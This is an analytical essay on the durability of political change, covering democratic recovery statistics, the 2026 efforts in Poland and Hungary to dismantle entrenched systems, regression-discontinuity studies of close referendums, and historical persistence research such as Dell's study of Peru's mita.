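A country can complete a U-turn and start declining again the next year, so Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) asked in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* how many recoveries lasted. Of the 68 U-turns that had brought countries back to roughly their earlier level, they excluded 36 that began and ended outside democracy and two that began in democracies but did not restore it. They counted a recovery as enduring if the electoral index did not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. By this test, 81.8% of recoveries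 to democracy before 1994 endured, compared with only 10.5% since then.

The counts in the accepted manuscript do not fully agree. Removing 38 cases from 68 leaves 30, but the text lists 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, a total of 40. The percentages fit 9 of 11 and 2 of 19, which total 30. According to a note, five of the recent recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so nobody could yet tell whether they would endure. The 10.5% figure must include at least some of these as failures. Leaving out all five gives 2 of 14 or 2 of 16, depending on which total is right, so the failure rate would still be about 86% to 88%.

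Other features of the test may make recoveries look less durable than they are. A recovery that ended in 2020 could have failed by 2022 but could not yet have lasted five years, so counting early failures without allowing for unfinished cases exaggerates the failure rate. V-Dem also often dates the end of a recovery to the year before a fall of at least 0.03, which takes a country more than halfway to failing the test. This second problem affects the earlier period too, so it cannot explain the difference between the periods.

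The test also does not measure whether a country stayed democratic, since a weak democracy can pass it shortly before collapsing. The only two recent recoveries that passed were in Malawi and Mali, and both countries had become non-democracies by the sixth year. Mali then had coups in 2020 and 2021. A country can also fail the test while remaining a democracy, if its index falls from a high level. South Korea completed a U-turn in 2017 and must have failed, since it is not one of the two that passed, yet its institutions withstood a president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024.

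Bianchi and colleagues also leave out the 23 U-turns that ended well above their starting level. These could include some of the strongest recoveries, although the improvement did not always last. Thailand's U-turn ended in 2001, and its army seized power in 2006.

They give three reasons why recoveries fail. First, autocratic leaders leave behind laws and appointees that can block reform. In Brazil, the number of military personnel in senior government posts rose by 438 under Jair Bolsonaro. Second, new governments may want to keep the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had jailed him, won Zambia's presidency in 2021 promising democratic reform, but his government later obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Third, Western governments have cut their support for democracy abroad, while China, Russia and others offer alternative aid.

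Loyal appointees and ambitious successors also existed before 1994, so they cannot explain the fall in durability unless they have become more important. They may have, because an elected leader who changes the courts and civil service over several years can leave more lasting changes than a junta that closes parliament and soon reopens it. Some of the earlier recoveries also had different causes. The Netherlands, for example, regained its democracy when the German occupation ended, without its voters having to defeat the occupiers at an election. It would be fairer to compare recoveries from declines with similar causes, but with only 11 earlier cases there would be few matches.

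### Slow declines and full recoveries

Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, report a bleaker result. Of the 25 countries they count as having experienced democratic backsliding since 1990, only four have returned to their original level of democracy: Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka. Only Sri Lanka's recovery has lasted more than five years. Czechia's 2025 election returned to power Andrej Babiš, under whom the country had earlier backslid.

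The study uses V-Dem's liberal index and includes only declines that lasted at least five years, totalled at least 0.10 and never exceeded 0.084 in a single year. The last condition excludes coups and other sudden takeovers. The five-year minimum affects the result even more. The average decline in a U-turn lasted only 2.9 years, so the study largely excludes cases in which opponents stopped a decline early. It is therefore better evidence about prolonged erosion than about erosion in its early stages.

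The case list that the Carnegie Endowment published with the paper contains 25 episodes in 24 countries, as Nicaragua appears twice. Six are labeled as recoveries, the four in the paper's text plus Brazil and Ecuador. According to a note, Brazil would not qualify if its decline were dated from 2015, which Somer and McCoy consider more appropriate. Ten of the 25 episodes were still getting worse. Of the other 15, between four and six recovered, or 27% to 40%, which is closer to V-Dem's figures.

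A single imaginary country shows how the definitions diverge. Its index falls from 0.62 to 0.45 over three years, stays there for two, climbs to 0.57, and then slips to 0.50 within the next four. Nord and colleagues would record a U-turn that restored roughly the original level. Bianchi and colleagues would record a recovery that failed, because the later fall exceeds 0.05. Somer and McCoy would not include the country, because its decline took only three years. If the decline had taken five, they would record no full recovery, since 0.57 is below 0.62. (The example ignores the difference between the two indices.)

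| Study | Starting set | What counts as recovery | Time it must last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues, working paper | Finished declines, 1900–2022 | A rise of at least 0.10, starting within five years | None | 98 of 204; 32 of 46 since the mid-1990s |
| Nord and Lindberg | Declines in democracies since 1994 with a known outcome | Return to democracy after a breakdown | None | 42% of 49 |
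| Bianchi and colleagues | Recoveries to democracy since 1994 | Holding the level reached, within 0.05 | Five years | 2 of 19 |
| Somer and McCoy | Declines since 1990 lasting at least five years | Return to the full original score | None, or five years if "sustained" | 4 of 25; 1 sustained |

Most of these results are compatible because the V-Dem studies estimate the chance that a decline leads to a recovery, while Bianchi and colleagues estimate the chance that a recovery lasts. The V-Dem estimate helps in judging whether resistance to a new autocrat is hopeless, and the estimate by Bianchi and colleagues helps in judging whether democracy is secure after an election victory.

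Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same events in Sri Lanka. Somer and McCoy count it as the only sustained recovery, while Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of how damage persists. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, but officials loyal to his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, obstructed reform. In 2018 Sirisena himself tried to install Rajapaksa as prime minister, and in 2019 Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency. These events are consistent with Somer and McCoy's coding, which required only that the country stay above its low 2002 score of 0.341. Mass protests drove Rajapaksa's brother from office in 2022, and Sri Lanka later reached its highest democracy score ever.

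### Reversals in both directions

Transitions to democracy are also often reversed. V-Dem calls a period of democratization followed within five years by autocratization a *Bell-turn*. *Democracy Report 2026* counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more so. Twenty of the 44 were in Bell-turns, and ten of the 18 were in U-turns, the reverse sequence. Nearly half of the 62 countries in transition were therefore undoing a recent change in the opposite direction. Fourteen of the 20 countries in Bell-turns had been democracies at some point in the episode, and only four of those still were.

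The same source gives a success rate of 70% for autocracies that begin to democratize, because seven of the ten former autocracies still democratizing in 2025 had become democracies. Those ten exclude countries where democratization had already failed, so the rate overstates the chance of success for a country that is just starting.

Some recoveries from autocratization are already reversing. Ecuador's recovery ended in 2022, and its score has since fallen enough to put it on V-Dem's watchlist of potential autocratizers. Zambia is slipping back towards autocracy, though it still technically qualifies as a U-turn. Sources classify Moldova differently. V-Dem's 2024 working paper counted it as a successful U-turn, with a decline and recovery between 2013 and 2022. Somer and McCoy record a recovery that began in 2018 and stalled in 2022. V-Dem's latest data classify the country as a Bell-turn,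 counting the recovery as the rise before a new decline.

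## Poland and Hungary: two attempts to undo an entrenched system

Poland is one of only four countries that Somer and McCoy count as fully recovered from democratic backsliding, but control of its constitutional court is still in dispute. The Law and Justice party (PiS) filled the court with its own appointees before voters removed the party from power in 2023. On 30 October 2026, a group of new judges took over from the court's old leadership while riot police held back protesters outside. In Hungary, voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power on 12 April 2026, and by 20 July the president chosen by his party, Fidesz, was out of office. Both new governments wanted to undo arrangements designed to survive a change of government, but only Hungary's had enough seats to amend the constitution.

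### Poland: too few votes to override a veto

PiS governed from 2015 to 2023 but never had the votes to amend the constitution, so it relied on ordinary laws and appointments. In 2015 its ally, President Andrzej Duda, refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had validly elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and PiS filled their seats with its own choices. A 2017 law let parliament pick most members of the council that nominates judges. PiS also took control of public broadcasting and required the president's consent to dismiss the national prosecutor.

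Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone takes part. PiS had needed only a simple majority to pass its laws, because the president signed them, so repealing them over a veto took more votes than enacting them had.

The coalition moved fastest where it needed no new law. Within weeks, the culture minister had used the state's powers as owner of public television and radio to replace their heads, and the justice minister had declared the national prosecutor's appointment invalid. Both moves were legally contested. Changes that needed a statute stalled. Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, recounts how the European Commission agreed to release frozen EU funds on the basis of a Polish action plan, which then failed because of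 Duda's vetoes. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, is also aligned with PiS.

The Tribunal looked easier to change, because the Sejm elects its 15 judges by simple majority for nine-year terms. If vacancies came up evenly, five seats would open every three years, and a new majority would need almost five years to choose eight judges. Poland's vacancies were bunched, and the coalition elected eight judges in 2026 alone. But new judges also have to take an oath. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes it as largely ceremonial, yet Nawrocki refused for months to receive it. His refusals were selective, and on 28 July he swore in one of the new judges, Sławomir Patyra, according to *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK* (Do Rzeczy, 2026).

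On 30 October one of the new judges, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy for 30 days. She then took charge under a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head. Four days later the eight new judges held a general assembly and decided that eight was a quorum. A quorum is usually two-thirds of the court, or ten judges, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Nawrocki and Święczkowski called the takeover a coup d'état, while four former presidents of the Tribunal sided with the government, according to dpa-AFX's *Ex-Gerichtspräsidenten stärken Polens Regierung den Rücken* (2026).

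Other courts have since taken conflicting positions. On 18 November three chambers of the Supreme Court held that the Tribunal's rulings are valid even if the government does not publish them, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026). On 26 November a disciplinary court suspended Święczkowski for 12 months, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026). A researcher who counted appointments would conclude that PiS lost control of the Tribunal in 2026, but could not yet record a reversal if the test were whether the president and the other courts accept the Tribunal's new leadership.

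### Hungary: cardinal laws and long terms

A *cardinal law* is a statute that Hungary's parliament can adopt or change only with a two-thirds majority. Such laws date from the transition to democracy and were meant to force parties to compromise on matters such as elections, courts and citizenship. Beáta Bakó explains in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that Fidesz kept them after 2010 and extended them to ordinary policy, including pensions, migration and some taxes. By the time Fidesz lost power, they covered about 35 areas, according to Gizińska's *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* (2026). Fidesz passed several hundred laws within those areas. Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (2026) describes Orbán's aim as tying the hands of the next ten governments.

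Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms and, in some cases, power over the next government. Its appointees on the Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. Officials chosen by the losing party could therefore, in principle, have forced the winner into a new election.

None of this could stop a party with two-thirds of the seats. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution alone. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past service, so it bars Orbán from returning, but it will also apply to Magyar. On 13 July parliament passed a much larger package, the 17th amendment, by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz and its ally boycotted, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional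 amendment allowing president's removal* (2026).

| Arrangement | Under Fidesz | After the 17th amendment |
|---|---|---|
| President | Five-year term | Tamás Sulyok's term ended; the next president serves until a new constitution, for five years at most |
| Constitutional Court judges | 12-year terms, no age limit | Nine-year terms, retirement at 70 |
| Head of the Constitutional Court | Chosen by parliament | Chosen by the judges |
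| Constitutional Court's review of tax and budget laws | Restricted | Full |
| Heads of the supreme court and the courts' administration | Nine-year terms; president free to choose the nominee | Six-year terms; president picks from up to three candidates proposed by judges |
| Budget Council | Veto over the budget | No veto |
| Cardinal laws | About 35 areas | Fewer; taxes, public finances, state assets and farmland removed |
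| Members of parliament | No term limit | 12 years, counting past service |

Sulyok signed the amendment on the last of the five days he had to do so. He said it had trampled on the rule of law "in the interest of power", as Spike (2026) reports in *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term*. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka in his place, according to Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026). Baka had been president of the Supreme Court until Orbán's judicial reforms cut his term short at the end of 2011. The European Court of Human Rights later found his removal unlawful.

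Much of the old system remains. On 1 September, the new age limit ended the terms of four of the 15 Constitutional Court judges, including the court's head. The other 11 won their seats while Fidesz controlled parliament. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) point out in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that the constitution still allows the government to suspend people's citizenship, restricts the rights of sexual minorities and permits the criminalisation of homelessness. The government has promised a new constitution after wide consultation and a referendum, a process it expects to take a year or more.

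### Whether repair may bend the rules

Critics of Magyar's government accuse it of copying Orbán, who also used a two-thirds majority to rush through constitutional changes aimed at particular people. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compares the new age limit for constitutional judges with a 2011 law that lowered the retirement age for all judges to 62. Fidesz used that law to force out senior judges, and the EU's Court of Justice found it unlawful. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the public had five days to comment on the 17th amendment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary legislation. The limit on parliamentary service will keep 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again. The European Conservative's *‘Restoring’ the Rule of Law*, which is hostile to Magyar's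 government, adds that the president's term is longer than parliament's so that a new government has to work with a president it did not choose.

In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Nóra Chronowski defends the removal as an exceptional step in a transition. She notes that the clause did not bar Sulyok from being nominated again. She also doubts that he was defending the rule of law, since in 2025 he had signed, without comment, an amendment that let a minister suspend people's citizenship with no legal remedy. Impeachment, the ordinary way to remove a president, requires proof of an intentional breach of the constitution, and the Constitutional Court conducts the case. Fidesz-era parliaments had elected the court's judges, so Tisza had little reason to expect impeachment to succeed.

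But the lack of a usable impeachment procedure justifies an exceptional one only if the president had to be removed. Drinóczi, in *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* (2026), proposes judging each case by how far the official can obstruct repair and how much they contributed to the damage. Hungary's president can delay laws and refer them to the Constitutional Court but cannot ultimately block them, so Drinóczi finds Sulyok's removal hard to justify. She thinks there is a stronger case for removing constitutional judges, who can annul laws, and perhaps a president whose veto parliament cannot override, as in Poland. The argument that lawful repair was otherwise blocked is therefore stronger for Poland than for Hungary, but Poland's parliament lacks the majority needed to remove its president.

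Delay could still have been expensive for Hungary, because the government had to meet a list of conditions to get about €10 billion in EU recovery money that was due to expire at the end of August. Nobody knows whether Sulyok would have used his powers to obstruct the measures those conditions required. He signed the amendment that ended his own term, but only after the government threatened to remove him if he refused.

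Fazekas and colleagues, who work for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, agree with parts of both cases. They accept that Sulyok's removal could be justified, but object that the government gave almost no reasons for it. They would also have ended the term of every Constitutional Court judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement. This would have removed more judges than the age limit did, but because of how they were chosen. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, is due to consider the dispute on 11–12 December 2026, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026).

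### How hard was Hungary's constitution to change?

On Tsebelis's index, a two-thirds vote in a single chamber scores about 0.67 before small adjustments, well below the average of 0.89. By that measure Hungary's constitution was easy to change, and the events of summer 2026 seem to confirm it. The long life of Orbán's system is only weak evidence against this, because Fidesz won every general election from 2010 to 2022, so the two-thirds rule never stopped a parliament that wanted to dismantle the system. Fidesz held a two-thirds majority for 14 of its 16 years in power, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). In the other two years, the rule probably constrained Fidesz more than any other party.

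Hungary's entrenched system faced its first real test in April 2026. If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, it would still have had a comfortable majority, but it could not have ended Sulyok's term by amendment, retired the four judges, abolished the Budget Council's veto or changed any cardinal law without help from other parties. Researchers might now be citing Hungary as a model of successful entrenchment, even though its constitution would have the same text and the same score. A disciplined party with two-thirds of the seats can amend any provision it wants to change.

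The electoral system made such majorities possible. According to Sadurski's *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment* (2026), Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, while Fidesz won 26% of the seats with 38% of the vote. If seats had matched votes, Fidesz would have had about 76 of the 199, more than the third needed to block any constitutional amendment or change to a cardinal law. In 2022, Fidesz had won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote. The main opposition alliance won 37% of the vote, which would have given it a blocking third in a proportional system. Such a system would have made Orbán's constitution harder to undo in 2026, but it would also have stopped him from amending it alone after 2022. This assumes that people would have voted the same way under different rules, which is doubtful because the existing system encourages tactical voting.

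Orbán's changes to the electoral system explain only part of this. About half of Hungary's members of parliament are elected in single-member constituencies, which favours the largest party. Fidesz increased that advantage by abolishing the second round of voting and giving winning candidates' parties extra list votes. But it had won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, before it made those changes.

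Tisza now plans a more proportional electoral system to keep any one party from winning a two-thirds majority, according to TASR's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). If the plan works, the constitution will become much harder to amend, but its rigidity score will stay the same. Tisza's own amendments would then be harder for a future Fidesz government to reverse than Orbán's were for Tisza.

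Poland's amendment rule is an even weaker guide to how hard the PiS system was to undo, because PiS had built that system from ordinary laws and appointments. The main obstacle was the president's veto over ordinary legislation, which an index of amendment rules does not measure. Estimating how hard such a system is to reverse requires counting the votes needed for each step and checking who holds each office and when their term ends.

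Hungary's much faster progress suggests that a constitutional majority matters a great deal, but we cannot tell how much from two countries that also differ in other ways. PiS had eight years to build its system while Fidesz had sixteen, and Hungary's president was weaker than Poland's. Hungary's changes are less than eight months old and mostly concern legal texts and personnel. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, argues that years of capture damaged the state itself and wore away democratic habits, which no amendment can restore. Most recent recoveries have not lasted five years, and no one will know before 2031 whether one in Hungary has.

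In both countries, the ruling party lost an election and gave up office. If entrenchment works well enough, the opposition never wins, so there is no attempt at repair to study. Poland and Hungary therefore probably make entrenched systems look easier to undo than they usually are.

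## Natural experiments on how long decisions last

Researchers can estimate counterfactual persistence by collecting hundreds of very close votes. The narrow defeats show roughly what would have happened to the narrow victories if a few people had voted the other way. This method is a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, such as 50% of a vote, as if chance had sorted them. It needs many cases because nobody can rerun a single one, such as Hungary's 2026 election, with Tisza nine seats short to see how much of Orbán's system would have survived.

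Comparing all measures that passed with all that failed would mostly measure popularity. Comparing statutes with executive orders has a similar problem, because the two may differ in how strong their organised supporters are. Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that presidents may act alone when the groups behind a policy are weak, and that this weakness also makes it easier for a successor to rescind the policy. Statutes could then outlast executive orders even if their legal status made no difference.

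Comparing very close votes removes most of this problem. If a measure gets 50.1% of the vote in one state and a similar measure gets 49.9% in another, the two electorates were about equally divided, and bad weather in a few counties could have swapped the results. If, across many such pairs, the state that passed the measure still has the policy decades later and the other does not, the measures' original popularity can't explain the difference.

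Regression discontinuity fails if somebody can choose which side of the threshold a measure lands on, for example by finding a few extra votes when the count is close. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, checked for this in American local votes on funding to preserve open land. Manipulation would leave too few results just below the threshold and too many just above it, and they found no such jump (*p* = 0.571). Where the margin was less than five points, towns that passed a measure and towns that rejected one also had similar incomes, education and other characteristics. When they ignored how close the votes were, their estimates differed from the regression discontinuity estimates by an order of magnitude.

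### A century of close referendums

In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. In a subset of states, he took every referendum that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%, and checked whether the policy, or some version of it, was in place in later years. A policy that voters rejected but the state adopted ten years later would therefore count as in place from then on.

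After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed are in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Among policies that passed, the share in place starts near 100% and declines gradually. Among those that failed, it starts near zero, rises in the first years and decades as supporters win later attempts, and then levels off. Observed survival is the share of passed policies in place, and counterfactual persistence is the difference between the two shares, which is about 40 percentage points after 100 years.

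Quoting the 80% as the effect of winning the vote would therefore overstate that effect by a factor of two. That figure is also a poor measure of how often states repealed these policies, because a state may have repealed one and later brought it back.

The gap closes slowly. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), gives an effect of over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. But the 100-year estimate can use only votes held before about 1923, while the 20-year estimate can also use votes from the rest of the century. If policies from the early 1900s were unusually durable or fragile, the later part of the curve will not apply to more recent policies.

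More than 60% of the narrowly defeated policies are still absent after a century. This contradicts a common assumption among people who fund policy campaigns, that winning a vote merely brings forward a policy that was coming anyway, typically by about five years. If that were right, nearly all the defeated policies would be in place within a decade or two, and the two lines would meet.

Freitas-Groff puts the half-life at about 50 years, but thinks the average policy is in place for at least 100 extra years because it passed. He says his results seem to suggest something like 150. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose the effect falls from 100 points to 50 over the first 50 years and to 40 over the next 50, then keeps shrinking at the slower rate. Adding up the effect in each year gives about 58 extra years in the first century and about 90 after it, so most of the 148-year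 total comes from years that nobody has observed. Asked about this kind of use, Freitas-Groff said he could see using 50 to 100 years instead, but that five or ten was too low by an order of magnitude.

### Why narrow decisions last

The gap alone does not explain why so few people overturn these decisions. Freitas-Groff tested several explanations, and most of them did badly:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What he found |
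|---|---|---|
| Nobody bothers to change trivial policies | More persistence for minor policies | No difference by judged importance or projected fiscal impact |
| Obsolete laws stay on the books | A smaller effect without obsolete policies | A larger effect |
| People come to like the policy they have | Changes of mind after the vote | No evidence of this |
| Policies create their own supporters | Support that grows over time | No evidence of this |
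| Interest fades after the vote | Less persistence where interest stays high | Somewhat less persistence |

Including obsolete laws makes policies that passed look less durable, because states often remove these laws from the statute book rather than leaving them there.

His preferred explanation is declining *salience*, meaning that people stop thinking about the issue. Suppose that public interest in an issue averages 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 but fluctuates, and that campaigners can get it onto the ballot only when interest is above 80. Interest on polling day is then far above its usual level, so it will probably fall afterwards, whichever side wins. That will make it hard for opponents to organise a repeal if the measure passed, or for supporters to organise a second attempt if it failed. Statisticians call this return to the usual level regression to the mean. It accounts for both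 lines on the graph without assuming that anyone changed their mind.

Policies that affected more people directly, or that had received more press coverage before the election season, persisted less. This fits the explanation, since people are likely to keep paying attention to such policies. The difference was modest, however, and most of the persistence remains even for well-known issues. A policy's projected fiscal impact made no difference, which suggests that attention matters more than the money at stake.

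The lack of evidence that policies gain new supporters counts against Coate and Morris' model, in which the recipients of a subsidy invest in keeping it, at least as a general account of referendum policies. It is weaker evidence about any one policy. A few firms that depend on a subsidy can defend it in the legislature without making it more popular, and a few dozen such cases could easily go unnoticed in an average over 800 policies on many subjects.

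Formal rules also seem to matter less than one might expect. Freitas-Groff compared states with different requirements for getting a measure onto the ballot and saw little difference in persistence. Ginsburg and Melton similarly found that stricter amendment rules did not clearly make constitutional amendments rarer. If inattention protects a policy, a demanding signature requirement makes little difference in the many years when nobody is collecting signatures. However, Freitas-Groff's comparison covers only moderate differences between American states, so it provides no evidence about a rule as strict as the one for amending the United States Constitution.

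The figures imply that a good number of the policies that persist through inattention are at odds with majority opinion, even though a policy that nobody thinks about is presumably not making many people angry. Suppose that each policy that narrowly passed has a twin that narrowly failed in another state, and that voters in the two states continue to hold the same views. After a century, 80 of 100 passed policies and 40 of their 100 twins are in place, so in at least 40 of the 100 pairs, one state has the policy and the other does not. The majority can agree with only one of these two outcomes, so in at least 40 of the 200 states, or 20%, most voters would choose the opposite outcome.

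This calculation assumes that having a policy does not change people's opinion of it, which is consistent with Freitas-Groff's findings. It doesn't show that voters mind the policies very much, since they were almost evenly split to begin with and the majority that now disagrees may be slight. Such policies are entrenched, but a determined group might reverse many of them fairly easily, because nobody is guarding them as PiS's allies have guarded its system in Poland.

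### Legislation, compromises and lopsided votes

Most laws never go to a referendum, so Freitas-Groff also collected data on congressional legislation and on referendums in other countries, and used existing data on laws passed by state legislatures. All three showed a similar pattern. The samples for Congress and foreign referendums are much smaller and cover shorter periods, so they show little more than that American state referendums are not a complete exception.

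Congress may differ in that a weaker version of a failed bill often passes later. Freitas-Groff found something similar for taxes. Supporters of a failed 3% tax can propose a 2% tax next, but supporters of a yes-or-no policy have less room to compromise. For negotiable policies, the original vote may therefore eventually make little difference to whether some version exists, but still affect how strong it is. Data that record only whether a policy is in place would miss this effect on its strength.

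A state may also achieve much the same result through a different policy. Freitas-Groff gives the example of voters rejecting an animal welfare law and the state then adopting another policy that shrinks the farming sector. His data count direct replacements but not looser substitutes like this one. He thinks such substitutes are uncommon, because they should be easier to find in some fields than in others, yet persistence is similar across topics. This inference is reasonable, but persistence could also be similar if substitution were equally common in every field.

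A regression discontinuity estimates the effect of winning for measures that could have gone either way. The estimate does not directly apply to a measure with 65% support, which would be more likely to pass later if it failed the first time. Some states require more than 50% of the vote, so measures there can fail narrowly despite clear majority support. Results for those measures were broadly similar, though statistically noisy. In simulations for a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff found that persistence after a century was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, which would reduce an effect of 40 points to about 30.

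The study also has too few cases on any one subject to show whether, say, pollution rules behave differently from the average. And a policy can stay in place long after it has stopped mattering. For example, a rule requiring railways to keep a fireman on every locomotive would have had no practical effect in a state where the last steam engine was retired decades ago.

### When losers try again

More than a third of the narrowly defeated policies in Freitas-Groff's data eventually came into force, many of them in the early years after the vote. Gill and colleagues examined those early years more closely, using data on 1,640 land preservation referendums held in 1,031 American municipalities from 1988 to 2012. Of these municipalities, 351 held more than one referendum. Residents were typically asked to approve a bond or a tax to buy open land or protect it from development.

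They counted the votes that followed each referendum. Park Ridge in New Jersey, for example, voted in 2003, 2009, 2010 and 2012. It held no further votes in the five years after the 2003 referendum. After the 2009 referendum, it held one within a year and two within three years, but the five-year count is missing because the data stop in 2012.

Municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure held 0.47 more referendums over the next five years than those that narrowly passed one, and they passed 0.28 more. A difference of about 0.3 referendums appeared within the first year, so many of the second attempts came quickly.

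The method estimates only the difference between municipalities where a measure failed and those where one passed, as Gill and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The figures therefore don't establish their conclusion that nearly half of municipalities try again after a failure and over a quarter succeed. A gap of 0.47 could mean that municipalities where the measure failed held 0.47 further votes on average and the others none, or that they held 0.77 and the others 0.30. Some municipalities where the measure passed did hold further votes, tending to ask for more money, so those where it failed must have averaged more than 0.47, although a few places that voted several times could account for part of that average. The database also does not show whether a second measure concerned the same land, so some of the later successes may have been new projects rather than reversals of the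 earlier defeat.

When municipalities voted a second time, support rose by about 11 points where the first measure had failed by less than ten points, and by about 4 points where it had narrowly passed. Voters may have become used to the idea. The rise may also be regression to the mean again, because municipalities in the data usually support land preservation by about ten points more than the threshold requires. A narrow defeat is then a below-average result, and a second vote would probably pass even if nobody changed their mind. These figures also cover only the places that chose to vote again, and advocates may have returned to the ballot where they expected to do better.

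Advocates did not seem to win by making large concessions. Municipalities where a first measure had failed asked for about 40% less money per resident the next time than those where one had passed. But this difference was smaller and not statistically significant among close votes, where a concession might have been most useful. Support was higher when the vote was moved to coincide with a presidential election, but few places changed the date or the method of funding, so there is little evidence on whether either change works.

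Advocates of land preservation are in close to the best position to try again after a defeat. Their measures usually pass, so they can reasonably blame a defeat on bad luck, and they can pursue the same lasting aim with a new proposal. Many of the policies Freitas-Groff studied probably lacked these advantages, and most of those that narrowly failed never came into force. Success may also be harder to reverse than failure. After 100 years, states had abandoned just over 20% of the policies that narrowly passed, but had adopted almost 40% of those that narrowly failed. The difference is more extreme for land preservation, because once a town has spent the money from a bond on a farm, residents who regret it cannot get the money back by voting again.

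The 40-point effect is the difference between winning a vote and losing it when the losers are free to try again. The effect of a campaign that nobody else would run should be larger, because without it there may never be another vote. Freitas-Groff estimated this effect at about 60 percentage points, using a method that Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein developed in 2010 for votes on school bonds. The method removes the contribution of later attempts and assumes that winning has the same effect on a first attempt as on any later one. By this estimate, if about 80 of 100 winning policies are in place after a century, only about 20 would be if they had lost and nobody had campaigned for them again. Freitas-Groff calls the assumption fairly strong, so the 60-point estimate is less secure than the 40-point one.

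### Effects that outlast an abolished institution

All these studies examine whether a rule is in place, while other research tests whether places still differ because of rules that ended long ago. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* defines its subject as causal effects that last a decade or more and explain differences between places in political, economic or social outcomes.

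Peru's *mita* is one of the best-known examples. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government forced more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared districts just inside the mita area with districts just outside it. This is also a regression discontinuity, but the threshold is a geographic boundary instead of a share of the vote. Dell used a stretch of the boundary in the southern Peruvian Andes where the terrain and ethnic make-up were similar on both sides.

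Nearly two centuries after the mita ended, household consumption was about 25% lower in the districts that had been subject to it, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. Dell traces the effect partly to land ownership. The colonial government kept large estates out of the mita area because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Estates developed outside it, and Dell argues that their owners later secured roads and other public goods that the mita districts lacked. On this account, abolishing forced labour did not change the pattern of landholding and public investment.

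Border comparisons are less secure than close votes. Nobody drew the boundary at random, so the method works only if nothing else that affects prosperity changes abruptly at the same line. Neighbouring districts also resemble each other for many reasons, including soil, weather, markets and roads, so they do not provide independent evidence. If a researcher has data on 200 districts that fall into ten groups of 20 practically identical neighbours, there are really only ten observations. The standard errors should be about four and a half times as large as they would be if all 200 districts were independent, and a seemingly overwhelming *t*-statistic of 5 would drop to about 1.1, which could easily be chance.

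The economist Morgan Kelly criticized the whole field of persistence research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Kelly generated meaningless data that varied smoothly across the map, as real geographical data do. Regressions of one such variable on another often produced highly significant results. Kelly then re-examined more than two dozen published studies, replacing the historical variable in each with this noise. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did.

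This shows that the published significance levels exaggerate the evidence for the historical explanations, though the explanations may still be right. The problem affects some studies more than others. Comparing districts close to a border removes some of the broad regional differences that make distant places hard to compare. But there was only one mita boundary, and the districts along it share many of the same local conditions, whereas Freitas-Groff's 800 votes took place in different states and decades. Researchers can test a border study by drawing many false boundaries across similar terrain and repeating the comparison. If gaps of 25% often appear along the false boundaries, the gap at the real one is weak evidence that the mita had an effect.

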